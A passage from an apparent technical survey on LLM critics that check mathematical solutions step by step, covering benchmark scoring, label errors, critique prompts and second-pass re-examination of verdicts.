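The weakest critics accept almost every step, including about nine in ten of the incorrect ones. They often accept a claim that the solver hasn't fully supported. In one response, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. The annotators rejected the step, but a mid-sized open critic, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, accepted it without mentioning the gap in the reasoning.

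Weak critics can also reject too many solutions. On the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed only 0.8% of the sound solutions. Because it claimed errors nearly everywhere, it named the right step in 32.0% of the flawed ones, compared with 28.2% for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Balanced F1 correctly ranks the larger model higher, at 43.0 against 1.6.

### Comparing scores between tasks and papers

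A critic's score depends heavily on the task. GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed responses in Hard2Verify when it judged them step by step, but identified the exact first error in only 99 when asked for it directly. Part of this gap arises because locating an error is harder than detecting one. People also find errors hard to locate. Zheng and colleagues' first three experts agreed on 80.1% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions, but on less than half of the flawed ones.

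The rest of the gap comes from the prompt. If a critic is asked for a verdict on every step, and the first step it marks wrong is taken as the first error, GPT-5's score rises from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8. *Hard2Verify* suggests that judging each step makes a model check more closely. But of the 23 models tested both ways, only 12 improved. The other 11 got worse, including Seed-OSS-36B, which dropped from 45.2 to 33.6. Strong critics gained most, so step-by-step verdicts probably help only a model that can judge individual steps well.

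Hard2Verify also labels steps incorrect if they build on an earlier mistake, so flawed responses contain about five incorrect steps on average. Scoring a critic on every step can therefore credit or penalize it several times for a single mistake, depending on whether it catches the mistake and rejects the steps that follow from it.

The same results show that false alarms accumulate more slowly than multiplying per-step acceptance rates would suggest. GPT-5 accepts 94.4% of correct steps. If these false alarms were independent, it would pass only about 58% of sound responses of average length, but it passes 85.7%. The false alarms must cluster together or fall mostly on the correct steps of flawed responses.

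#### The guessing line

Hard2Verify compares critics with a random guesser that scores 50, assuming that guessing gives acceptance and detection rates of 50% each. This baseline is fair for judging single steps, where a coin toss is right half the time, but it doesn't suit the task of naming the first error, because responses average 9.3 steps and only one step is the right answer.

A guesser that outputs "no error" half the time and otherwise picks a step at random would pass 50% of sound responses but name the right step in only about 5% of flawed ones, for a balanced F1 of about 10. Changing how often it outputs "no error" would raise the score to about 12 at most. A guesser that favored the steps where errors usually fall would do somewhat better, but still score far below 50.

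By this measure, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's 37.3 is far above chance, although the paper describes it as significantly below random guessing. The figure is also rough, because the PRM's published rates fit a sample of only 18 sound and 82 flawed responses, about half the benchmark. With a sample that small, one sound response changes its acceptance rate by more than five points. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct does score below chance. It named the right step in only 2 of the 158 flawed responses because it accepted nearly all of them as sound.

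#### Sampling and averages

Papers also differ in how they obtain a verdict. Zheng and colleagues' main results use a majority vote over eight attempts for open models but a single attempt for GPT-4o and o1-mini, so the two groups' scores are not directly comparable. The open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5 with the vote, ahead of GPT-4o's 61.9, but averaged only 49.1 with a single attempt that always chose the most likely next word. Generating text that way may suit a reasoning model badly, so the vote may not explain the whole gap between QwQ's two scores.

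Averages from different papers should also cover the same test sets before they are compared. Yang and colleagues' overall score averages six sets, the four parts of ProcessBench plus MR-GSM8K and PRM800K. That score is 59.7 for a PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels. The average over the ProcessBench parts alone is 57.0, close to the 56.5 that Zheng and colleagues reported for the same model, so the core measurement reproduces well.

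### Models released in 2026

GPT-5's scores on Hard2Verify date from 2025. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, each of which experts had labelled valid or invalid. The critic judges the whole proof, so the closest comparison is Hard2Verify's whole-response task.

On verdicts alone, GPT-5.5 did best, with a balanced F1 of 76.0. It passed 78.9% of valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of invalid ones. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro was close behind at 74.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 were much more lenient. Gemini passed 94.0% of valid proofs but rejected only 49.0% of invalid ones, for a score of 64.4. Claude passed 96.4% and rejected 37.9%, for a score of 54.4.

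These scores are lower than GPT-5's 89.5 on whole responses in Hard2Verify, but the new set is much harder. The open model gpt-oss-120B scored 83.7 on Hard2Verify and 55.0 here. One reason is that Kong and colleagues ran an automatic verifier several times on each candidate proof and kept only those with conflicting verdicts, which removed the obvious cases.

The newer results also qualify the pattern in Hard2Verify, where the ranking of critics roughly follows their ability to solve hard problems. Kong and colleagues compared how well 11 models and model settings wrote proofs for 31 doctoral-level problems with how well they judged 91 proofs of the same problems. Critics also had to give adequate reasons for rejecting a proof. Proof-writing ability had a rank correlation of 0.78 with detection but only 0.21 with balanced F1, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are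 unrelated. The correlation with balanced F1 was lower because the better provers also tended to reject more valid proofs. These figures are rough, given so few models and problems, but they suggest that skill at solving problems helps a critic find errors without helping it judge which ones are serious enough to invalidate a proof.

### When the label is wrong

All these scores treat the human label as correct. If the annotators overlook an error and the critic finds it, the benchmark counts a false alarm and the critic's acceptance rate goes down. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that ProcessBench may contain such labeling errors, particularly for Olympiad-level problems.

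Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined how often this happens in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. They had models check whole proofs from IMO-GradingBench, a set of human-graded solutions to Olympiad-level problems. Only proofs with full marks (7 out of 7) counted as sound. Their method checked each proof several times, in progressively smaller pieces, and rejected it if any check reported an error. The researchers then read objections to proofs that the graders had passed.

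The objections were sorted into three groups. A critical objection identified an error that undermined the proof, or a gap that was hard to fill. A minor objection pointed to a typo or an easily fixed slip. The rest were nonsense, in which the model had misunderstood the problem or made a groundless complaint.

| Critic | Objections reviewed | Critical | Minor | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
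| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Eight of Gemini 3 Pro's 10 supposed false alarms identified critical errors that the graders had missed, while 18 of the small Qwen model's 20 were nonsense. Faulty labels therefore affect strong and weak critics differently.

Suppose graders label 100 proofs sound and 100 flawed, but 8 of the "sound" proofs contain an error the graders missed. A strong critic passes 90 of the "sound" proofs, and its 10 objections include all 8 missed errors. It also rejects 80 of the proofs labelled flawed, so it scores 84.7 on the benchmark. With corrected labels, 92 proofs are sound and 108 are flawed. The critic passes 90 of the sound proofs and rejects 88 of the flawed ones, which raises its score to 88.9.

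A weak critic passes 80 of the proofs labelled sound, and only one of its 20 objections identifies a missed error. It rejects 40 of the proofs labelled flawed, for a score of 53.3. Under the corrected labels, it passes 73 of 92 sound proofs and rejects 41 of 108 flawed ones, and its score falls to 51.4. The faulty labels understated the strong critic's score, slightly overstated the weak one's, and made the gap between them look about six points smaller. Against those labels, a critic that made no mistakes would have scored only 95.8.

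Huang and colleagues conclude that verification benchmarks are no longer reliable for the strongest models. Their review is too small and one-sided to give that conclusion much support. It covers 10 to 20 objections per model, and the researchers judged objections that their own method had raised. They looked for errors that the graders had missed but not for sound proofs that the graders had wrongly marked down, which would bias the scores differently. The review also covers verdicts on whole proofs in IMO-GradingBench, so it gives no error rate for the step labels in Hard2Verify or ProcessBench.

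Kong and colleagues found something different when they examined GPT-5.5's false alarms. The model had rejected 95 valid proofs, and they attributed 94 of those rejections to excessive strictness. It often treated a conventional omission, an equivalent wording or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. The labels in their set were mostly right, so it was fair to mark the critic down for disagreeing with them.

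In both reviews, strong critics rarely objected without any reason. The reviews differ on how serious the objections were, perhaps partly because of the grading standard. Kong and colleagues' experts separated fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, which need only a small correction. They still counted a proof as valid if all its errors were recoverable. By their standard, a critic that reports a real but repairable gap is too strict, but under competition marking the same gap could keep the proof from getting full marks. Nearly half of GPT-5's objections in Huang and colleagues' review were minor in this sense, and whether they count as false alarms depends on how complete a proof has to be.

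## Writing the first critique of each step

A critic can read the problem and the solution once and critique every step in one reply. It can also be called separately for each step, in which case it rereads the same text each time and critiques only the step named in the prompt.

### One pass or one call per step

Yang and colleagues used separate calls to produce their training examples, because models that critique a whole solution in one reply tend to write very little about each step. The first critique of step i and its verdict come from

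(cᵢ, jᵢ) ~ π(· | P, s₁, …, sₙ, target = sᵢ),

where π is the model and the other symbols keep their earlier meanings. The model can see the later steps, but the prompt tells it to judge only step i.

Critiquing a correct 10-step solution takes one call if the critic checks all the steps together, or 10 if it makes a separate call for each step. If the first error is in step 4, a critic that works in order and stops at the first error needs four calls, while one that runs its calls in parallel still needs 10. The critic rereads the whole solution in each call, so 10 calls on a 1,000-word solution mean reading 10,000 words, unless the software caches the shared text. Doubling the number of steps doubles both the number of calls and the amount of text read in each, so the total reading quadruples.

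*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the extra calls improve accuracy. Experts judged model-written solutions to 204 competition problems, and the researchers then compared having a critic judge the whole solution at once with having it judge each step in a separate call. The step-by-step system rejected a solution if it rejected any step. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the critic, ordinary F1 for finding flawed solutions was 75.9 for whole-solution judgments and 83.4 for step-by-step judgments.

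That gain is hard to interpret. On the 146 problems that asked for an answer instead of a proof, about 60% of the solutions were flawed, so a critic that rejected every solution would score about 75. The step-by-step prompt also lists errors to look for, such as circular reasoning and guessing from examples, and that list may account for some of the gain.

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, ran a closer comparison of one-pass judging and their own method, using GPT-5.4 mini on Hard2Verify. Their method rewrites a proof as self-contained blocks, each with its premises, conclusion and argument, and then checks each block in a separate call. They ran each method eight times and rejected a step if any run rejected it. Both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps, but the block method flagged 28% fewer steps that the annotators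 had passed.

Judging the original steps in separate calls did worse than the full block method, whether the model was given the whole solution or only the step. Judging the rewritten proof in one call did better than judging the original in one call, so at least part of the benefit comes from the rewriting. One example suggests why rewriting helps. A proof showed that a set can't contain both a number d and its negative −d, and a later lemma treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. In the rewritten version, the earlier result appeared right next to the argument that misused it, and the model found the mistake.

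Separate calls are a sensible way to get longer critiques, but the evidence that they improve verdicts on their own is thin.

### What the prompt asks for

Yang and colleagues prompt the model to critique only the named step. The model must check whether the step is consistent with the problem and the earlier steps, and verify any calculations. It must write out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

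The order of reasons and verdict matters, since a verdict that comes first can't draw on the reasons after it. In *Critic-CoT*, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained one critic to analyse each step before giving a verdict and another to give only verdicts. On competition problems, the critic that wrote its reasons rejected 73.7% of the solutions with wrong answers, compared with 35.9% for the other. It also raised more false alarms, as only 66.1% of its rejections were of solutions with wrong answers, compared with 80.2% for the other. The published rates imply that the two critics judged different sets of solutions, so the comparison is approximate, but the difference in errors caught is large.

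Single-pass prompts need extra rules to keep the critic from skipping steps or judging several at once. The *Critic-CoT* prompt forbids grouped judgments such as "Step 7 to Step 24" and bans the phrase "partially correct". Each critique must end with a fixed sentence that calls the step correct or incorrect. The prompt in *STRIDE* (2026) gives the critic the number of steps in the solution and requires one analysis for each.

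Another choice is whether the critic should solve the problem itself. *Variation in Verification* (2025) distinguishes verifiers that solve all or part of the problem themselves from those that only inspect the given reasoning. For step 3 of the running example, the first kind might count the qualifying integers, get 28 and conclude that 32 is wrong. The second kind might check whether any number is on both lists. Solving the problem provides an independent check, but the critic can make its own mistakes. If it also forgot the overlap, it would get 32 and the step would look correct.

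One of the baseline prompts in *AgentV-RL* (2026) tells the critic to check the algebra, the edge cases and the conditions of any theorems, but not to solve the problem again, except for trivial local derivations. It also supplies the expected answer and tells the critic to use it to find the wrong step, so the prompt only works for problems whose answer is already known.

### First error or every step

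A single-pass prompt can instruct the critic to give only the index of the first error, or to judge every step so that software can find the first one marked incorrect. On *Hard2Verify*, judging every step helped some critics and hurt others. The counts behind their scores, calculated from the published rates, show what changed.

| Critic | Prompt | Sound responses passed (of 42) | First errors located (of 158) | Balanced F1 |
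|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | First error | 33 | 99 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5 | Every step | 36 | 107 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | First error | 22 | 83 | 52.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Every step | 34 | 81 | 62.8 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | First error | 37 | 48 | 45.2 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Every step | 41 | 32 | 33.6 |

The paper attributes the gain to closer checking of each step. This fits the results for GPT-5, which located eight more errors, but not those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which located two fewer. Gemini's whole gain came from accepting 12 more error-free responses. Perhaps asking for the first incorrect step leads the model to expect one, even though the prompt allows the answer "no error".

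Seed-OSS-36B also became more lenient. It already passed most sound responses, so it had little to gain, and it missed 16 more errors. Of the 23 critics, 19 passed more sound responses when they judged every step. The prompt therefore seems to help critics that reject too much and hurt some that already miss errors. The paper advises users to test both prompts on the critic they plan to use, which seems right given how much the results vary.

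### Critiques written with help

A critic that is producing training examples can use help that it won't have later. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, give it a correct reference solution. Their method, SCRIT, has four stages:

1. The model analyses the reference solution and notes the main ideas, the key steps and the likely pitfalls.
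2. It critiques the other solution step by step, using that analysis, and stops at the first error.
3. It states whether the solution is correct and gives the first-error index.
4. It writes a corrected solution that keeps the original steps up to the error.

For the running example, the reference might include the calculation 20 + 12 − 4 = 28 and an explanation that four numbers are multiples of both 3 and 5. After analysing it, the model would look for a subtraction in step 3.

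Tang and colleagues tested the value of the reference by training the same model on critiques of the same solutions, written either with or without one. The trained critics had no reference at test time. The error-finding score was 37.8 before training. It rose to 45.1 with the reference-based critiques, but levelled off at about 38.7 with the unaided ones. These scores aren't comparable with ordinary ProcessBench results, because the critic also had to produce a valid correction and could place the error one step off. Still, the gap suggests that the reference made the critiques much better training material.

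A reference also reveals the answer. Tang and colleagues found critiques that approved all the working and then rejected the final answer because it didn't match the reference. In the running example, such a critique would pass steps 1 to 3 and reject step 4 because the answer should be 7/15. It would correctly judge the solution wrong, but it would give the wrong step index and never mention the double counting. Tang and colleagues filter out many of these critiques by testing the corrections.

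The reference itself can be wrong. SCRIT treats a solution as correct if its final answer matches one that a mathematics model produced earlier. In a human check of 100 problems, only about 85% of those earlier answers were right.

Zheng, Lou and colleagues went further and hinted at the verdict. For problems from the MATH dataset, they gave GPT-4-Turbo each wrong solution with a reference solution and a note that there could be a mistake. For correct solutions, they told the model that every step was correct. The hints reduced the number of attempts needed to get a usable critique. They then used another call to remove phrases such as "according to the reference", since the trained critic would not have a reference solution.

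The researchers kept a critique of a wrong solution only if it reported an error and its correction reached the known answer. In a manual check, 85% of the critiques kept for wrong MATH solutions identified both the first error and the reason for it, compared with 86% for the easier GSM8K problems. Even after filtering, roughly one critique in seven had the wrong step or the wrong reason. The researchers gave hints for MATH but not for GSM8K, which may have made up for the extra difficulty of MATH, though the comparison isn't controlled.

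Hints can bias a critic because they give it the conclusion before it has examined the steps. A model told that a solution contains a mistake may flag a correct step, and one told that there is no mistake may justify an incorrect one. The second risk is greater when researchers sort solutions by final answer, as Zheng, Lou and colleagues did in their second round of data collection. If their own critic reported an error in a MATH solution with the right answer, they ran it again, up to 16 times. If it never judged the solution correct, they prompted GPT-4-Turbo with the hint that all the steps were correct.

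That hint would be false for the lucky variant of the running example, in which a miscount of 8 and a faulty addition lead to 7/15. A critic that objected to step 2 would be right, but the procedure would discard its critique and prompt for one that approved both errors. Such cases are probably a minority. Zheng, Lou and colleagues checked 100 MATH solutions by GPT-4-Turbo that had correct answers and found a wrong step in seven. But a step-level critic would be most useful in these cases, because the final answer doesn't reveal the error.

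### Critiques that repeat the step

Without help, a first critique often fails by following the solver's reasoning and agreeing with it. Yang and colleagues describe such critiques as echoing the original step, and Tang and colleagues call the behaviour "rubber-stamping". For step 3 of the running example, the failed critique might read:

> Step 1 found 20 multiples of 3, and step 2 found 12 multiples of 5. 20 + 12 = 32, correct.

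This critique appears to follow all of the prompt's instructions. It uses the earlier steps, checks the calculation and gives its reason before its verdict. But it only checks whether 20 and 12 make 32, not whether their sum is the number of integers divisible by 3 or 5. To find the error, the critic has to check something the solver didn't, such as whether any number is on both lists.

A critic that only retraces what is written is especially likely to miss omissions, since there is no false statement to catch. In one *Hard2Verify* response, Claude Sonnet 4 split an Olympiad proof into cases and left one out. The annotators rejected the step, but Seed-OSS-36B accepted it.

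A longer critique isn't always better. To illustrate echoing, Yang and colleagues use a problem about four consecutive positive even integers, starting with x, whose sum is a perfect square y². One step in the solution is that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. A small untrained model repeats this step and accepts it. Their trained critic examines it at length, wrongly concludes that y only has to be even, and rejects it.

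But the claim is true. Writing y = 2k gives x = k² − 3, and since x is even, k must be odd, which makes both y − 2 and y + 2 multiples of 4. The trained critic derived x = k² − 3 but overlooked the condition that x is even. A strict marker could still reject the step because the solver didn't justify the claim, but the trained critic rejected the claim as false in its long critique. The short critique accepted the claim without checking it.

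Yang and colleagues don't rely on the first critique alone, but follow it with a second.

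## Re-examining the first critique from another angle

Yang and colleagues follow every first critique with a second one, whether or not the first verdict was right. They prompt the same model again (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) and add the first critique and its verdict to the prompt:

(cᵢ′, jᵢ′) ~ π(· | P, s₁, …, sₙ, cᵢ, jᵢ, target = sᵢ).

As before, π is the model, P is the problem, cᵢ is the first critique of step sᵢ, and jᵢ is that critique's verdict. The primes mark the second critique and its verdict. The sign ~ means the model samples its output, so the same prompt can produce a different critique each time. The prompt contains no human label and no reference solution.

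The model can either recheck the step by a different method or look for flaws in the first critique. Either way, it writes its reasoning before giving a verdict on the step. The model is also prompted to consider how it would judge the step without referring to the first critique, which may be hard when it can see that critique.

The first critique may reach the right verdict for a false reason. It might, for instance, accept step 1 of the running example but say that the multiples of 3 stop at 57. The second critique should then correct the reason and keep the verdict. A critique can also reason correctly but record the wrong verdict. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a judge model sometimes reasoned that a claim was false and then recorded it as supported. A second pass that includes both cᵢ and jᵢ may catch the mismatch.

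### Ways to change the angle

The prompt leaves the choice of method to the model. In mathematics, there are at least five useful ones:

| Change of angle | Step under review | What the check finds |
|---|---|---|
| Small case | n lines, no two parallel and no three through one point, cut the plane into 2ⁿ regions | Three lines make 7 regions, not 8 |
| Substitution back | √(x + 6) = x, so x = 3 or x = −2 | Putting in −2 gives 2 = −2 |
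| Second derivation | 32 integers from 1 to 60 are divisible by 3 or 5 | 32 are divisible by neither, which leaves 28 |
| Counterexample | n² + n + 41 is prime for every positive integer n | n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41 |
| Unstated condition | x² = 5x, so x = 5 | Dividing by x assumes that x isn't 0, and 0 is also a solution |

Each method misses some errors. A small case can refute a general rule but can't prove it. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 1 to 39 but not for n = 40. Substituting answers back into the equation catches false solutions but not missing ones. In the last row, x = 5 passes that test, so the critic has to examine the division to find the lost solution.

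For step 3 of the running example, the first critique checked that 20 + 12 = 32 and accepted the step. A useful second critique could read:

> The first critique checks the sum but not whether adding the two counts is valid. The same method can be tested on the numbers from 1 to 15. There are 5 multiples of 3 and 3 multiples of 5, so it gives 5 + 3 = 8 numbers. Only 7 qualify (3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12 and 15), because the method counts 15 twice. Between 1 and 60 it also counts 30, 45 and 60 twice, so the step is incorrect.

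Anyone can check the list of seven numbers. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires every critique to include this kind of evidence, which it calls a witness. For a claim that an answer is wrong, the witness might be a counterexample, a violated constraint, a failing test or an internal contradiction.

*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) gives an example of how much a fresh derivation can matter. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, repeated a solution's algebra and accepted the equation a⁴ − 152a² + 196 = 0. When the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it stricter, it expanded the expression itself, got 197 where the solution had 152, and found the error.

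A second derivation can also mislead. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that judges which answered the question themselves got much better at spotting wrong answers if their own answer was right. A judge whose own answer was wrong could use it to reject a correct one. In the running example, a critic could make a different mistake. If it counted the integers from 1 to 60 that are divisible by neither 3 nor 5 and forgot to subtract that count from 60, it would get 32, the same number as the solver, and take the match as confirmation.

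### What the correction counts show

Yang and colleagues report how often the first verdict agreed with the human label in the data they kept:

| Human label | Steps | First verdict right | First verdict wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 23,706 | 22,968 | 738 | 3.1% |
| Incorrect | 4,100 | 3,535 | 565 | 13.8% |

The second critique gave the right verdict on all 27,806 steps, including the 1,303 that the first critique got wrong.

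The record is perfect because the researchers kept only second critiques whose verdict matched the human label. They sampled the first critique of each step once but the second 16 times, at a setting that makes the output more varied, then picked one of the matching second critiques at random. If any step in a solution had no matching second critique, they dropped the whole solution.

Sixteen attempts can make a weak second pass look reliable because, as with sampled continuations, one success is enough. If a second pass would correct a certain wrong verdict only one time in ten, there is about an 81% chance that the table will show it as corrected. Selection also hides damage, because the researchers would keep the one second critique that left a right verdict unchanged even if the other 15 overturned it.

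Dropping solutions probably also makes the first critiques look better. If all 16 second critiques of a step were wrong, the first critique was probably wrong too, and none of these steps appear in the table. The same model located only 31.0% of the first errors in the PRM800K test set when it checked each solution in a single reply. That task is harder, because the model must also judge every earlier step correct. The figures aren't directly comparable, but the 13.8% is still a poor guide to how often the model misses errors.

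This selection makes sense for training data, because a critic should learn from second critiques that reach the right verdict. Measuring unaided correction would require the share of all 16 attempts that reached the right verdict, reported separately for steps where the first verdict was right and steps where it was wrong. The paper doesn't give those shares.

### When no label picks the critique

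In ordinary use, there is no label for choosing among 16 attempts. *ScalePRM* makes its training data by having one model write a critique, criticise it and merge the two. The second critique can fail by repeating the first, deferring to it or overturning a correct verdict.

The finished critic that Yang and colleagues trained on merged critiques repeats itself in their case study. One step gives the remainders when 1, 2, 4 and 8 are divided by 5. The critic checks the four divisions, writes that it will consider the step "from a different perspective", and then does the same four divisions again. This does no harm because the step is correct, but it adds no new evidence.

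The critic then misses an error in the next step, which multiplies the remainders of 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ⁺¹ to get the remainder of 2ⁿ⁺². This fails at n = 0, where the product is 1 × 2 = 2 but the remainder of 2² is 4. The critic picks this good small case and does the multiplication, but it compares the result with 2¹ instead of 2², so it accepts the pattern and reports the first error one step later.

Asking a model to look again may change nothing. In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026), judge models changed none of 200 decisions after a neutral second prompt. When the researchers argued against the decisions, the judges reversed 49% of them and agreed less with human judgments. The reversal rate was 19.4% in a fairer test, where the side the researchers argued for didn't depend on the judge's first decision. A second pass needs a specific task, but a prompt that pushes a model to disagree can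 make it do so without any new evidence.

Deference is a risk because the first verdict is in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that seven of eight judge models gave lower scores when they also saw details of a revision and an earlier score. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) sorts the harmful changes that follow a suggested verdict into three kinds. Applied to step 3, with a first critique that accepted it, they would look like this:

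- The critic asserts something it hasn't established, such as that the two lists have no number in common.
- It skips a decisive check that it would otherwise have run, such as the count from 1 to 15.
- It sees that 15 is on both lists and explains the problem away.

A model can take these shortcuts and still reach the right verdict. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critics whose verdicts were right had redone the work in 95% to 100% of their reviews. But when a weaker model was the judge, reviewers called 30% to 75% of its correct rejections lucky, because it hadn't done the work to justify them.

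The third failure comes from too much criticism. Hou, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Critique*, report that critiquing every answer "over-corrects answers that were already sound". They tested answers, not verdicts on steps, but prompting a model to find flaws in a sound first critique carries a similar risk.

### Verdicts repaired and verdicts spoiled

Whether a second pass helps depends on the balance between two kinds of change, which *Jagged Judges* (2026) calls corrective and corrupting. Let e be the share of first verdicts that are wrong, r the share of those that the second pass repairs, and s the share of right verdicts that it spoils. The share of right verdicts then changes by

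e × r − (1 − e) × s.

In Yang and colleagues' data, e is 1,303 out of 27,806, or 4.7%. Even if an unaided second pass repaired every wrong verdict, it would lower overall accuracy if it spoiled more than 4.9% of the right ones. If it repaired half of the wrong verdicts, the limit would be about 2.5%. The limit is higher on incorrect steps, where the first pass is wrong more often. A second pass that repaired all 565 missed errors could spoil up to 16% of the right verdicts on those steps without lowering accuracy on them.

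A second critic that reviews only rejected items gives an unfair measure of r and s, because its errors on accepted items stay hidden. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore had a second judge examine all 4,128 predictions in its test, including those that had passed.

Some verdicts change only because of random sampling. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) ran judges three times on solutions without inserted errors. One judge, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, gave conflicting verdicts on 22% of them, while two others did so on 2% and 7%. A fair test of re-examination would therefore compare the second pass with a fresh first pass that doesn't see the earlier critique.

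Fewer false alarms can also come from leniency. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, tested three models on ProcessBench after placing a check and repair of a different solution earlier in the conversation. False alarms fell by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with unrelated text of the same length. The researchers detected no improvement in the models' ability to tell sound solutions from flawed ones, but the models had become less likely to report errors. A test using only sound solutions would have counted this as improvement.

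#### Rechecking the same verdict

*Temporal Consistency for LLM Reasoning Process Error Identification* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment on mathematics. Five copies of a model each look for the first error in a solution. Each copy then rechecks its own earlier answer and reasoning without seeing those of the others. The process uses no labels and stops when the most common answer has stayed the same for three rounds and the share of copies giving it hasn't fallen, or after ten rounds.

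The researchers compared this method with a single attempt, a majority vote of five, and a debate in which the copies see one another's answers before answering again. The scores are balanced F1 on ProcessBench:

| Model | Single attempt | Majority vote | Debate | Repeated recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 65.9 | 66.8 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9 | 54.2 | 54.6 | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.8 | 64.8 | 61.7 | 71.3 |
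| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.3 | 48.9 | 57.6 | 67.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.4 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 35.5 |

Rechecking gave the best score for every model. Its first round amounts to a vote of five, so most of the gain over the majority vote probably comes from the later rounds, which must have repaired more verdicts than they spoiled. Balanced F1 measures only the net effect, so these rounds could still have spoiled many verdicts. The method also needs more calls per solution, at least 15 and up to 50, compared with 5 for the vote and 10 for the debate.

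The gain for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct may come from withdrawing false alarms. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, this model rejected nearly every sound solution to the hardest problems. Withdrawing some of those false alarms on a second look would raise its score a lot, even if it found no new errors.

#### Asking for more errors

Song (2026) got the opposite result in *More Rounds, More Noise*. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five inserted errors. Ordinary F1 was 0.376 after one round of review. It fell to 0.303 in the main two-round version, in which the reviewer asked questions, read answers from a separate session and reviewed the piece again.

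On average, the second round added 0.37 true findings and 3.24 false ones per piece. In half of the pieces, it found no new real errors. A second review from scratch, without the questions and answers, did even worse, adding 0.43 true findings and 4.47 false ones. Song attributes this to the model having already found the easy errors in the first round and then inventing others because the prompt asked for more.

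The design of the second pass probably explains much of the difference from Guo, Wu and colleagues' result. Their second pass could withdraw an earlier verdict, while Song's added new findings to the old ones, so false alarms could only accumulate. Song also used different material and doesn't count verdicts on steps. Yang and colleagues prompt for one final verdict on a single step, which is closer to Guo, Wu and colleagues' design.

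Song also describes a problem that could affect any critique of a critique. When the reviewer could see the questions and answers, it sometimes criticised the answers instead of the work. In one pilot case, three of its four new findings were about the answers. Telling it not to do this reduced false findings only from 11.4 to 10.5 per piece. A step-level critic could make the same mistake by finding a real flaw in the first critique and rejecting a sound step because of it.

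#### Rechecking only the objections

A second pass can also check only the errors that the first pass reported. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) use one model for both passes. In the first pass, the model looks for errors in the whole solution and then in smaller parts of it. In the second, it sees the full problem and solution and classifies each reported error separately as not real, minor or substantial. The system rejects a solution only if the second pass gives enough support to at least one substantial error.

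Nie and colleagues compared this method with voting on whole solutions, with both set to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. With gpt-oss-120B, the method raised the share of invalid solutions rejected from 38.4% to 70.4% on problems from the Putnam competition, from 69.2% to 84.7% on Hard2Verify, and from 35.9% to 58.0% on research-level problems. The gains come from the wider search as well as the second pass, and the researchers chose the rejection thresholds using the test solutions. Rechecking objections can remove false alarms, but it can't recover an error that the first pass didn't report. In the running example, the first critique accepted step 3, so there would be no objection to recheck.

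#### A more capable or different reader

How much a second critique helps also depends on who reads it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, had people answer multiple-choice questions from school mathematics exams. People who compared two proposed answers were right 82.5% of the time, and people who also saw two such comparisons were right 90.6% of the time. A vote among comparisons of the first kind, with about the same total effort, reached 86.6%, so the extra effort explains only part of the gain.

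Language models gained less from the same extra level. On harder exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 47.7% to 50.8% and Qwen2.5-72B's from 61.7% to 64.1%. The gains and the test are both small, and the scores measure how often the models chose the right answer, not how well they judged steps.

A different model might catch errors that the first one misses. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system that searches for proofs and has verifiers from different model families check each attempt. In 3 of 12 rounds of checking, the Gemini verifier approved a supposed solution to an open problem and the GPT verifier rejected it. With the Gemini verifier alone, the system would have announced a solution three times. But the verifiers weren't re-examining each other's critiques, and 12 rounds are too few to estimate how often a second model helps.

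Disagreement doesn't show which critic is right, either. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* used a small model, phi4-mini, to check judgments by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Either model could be wrong when they disagreed, so the researchers also had people review the cases.

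## Merging written critiques into one

After the second pass, each step has two critiques and two verdicts, but the critic's output needs one of each. Yang and colleagues get there by calling the same model a third time:

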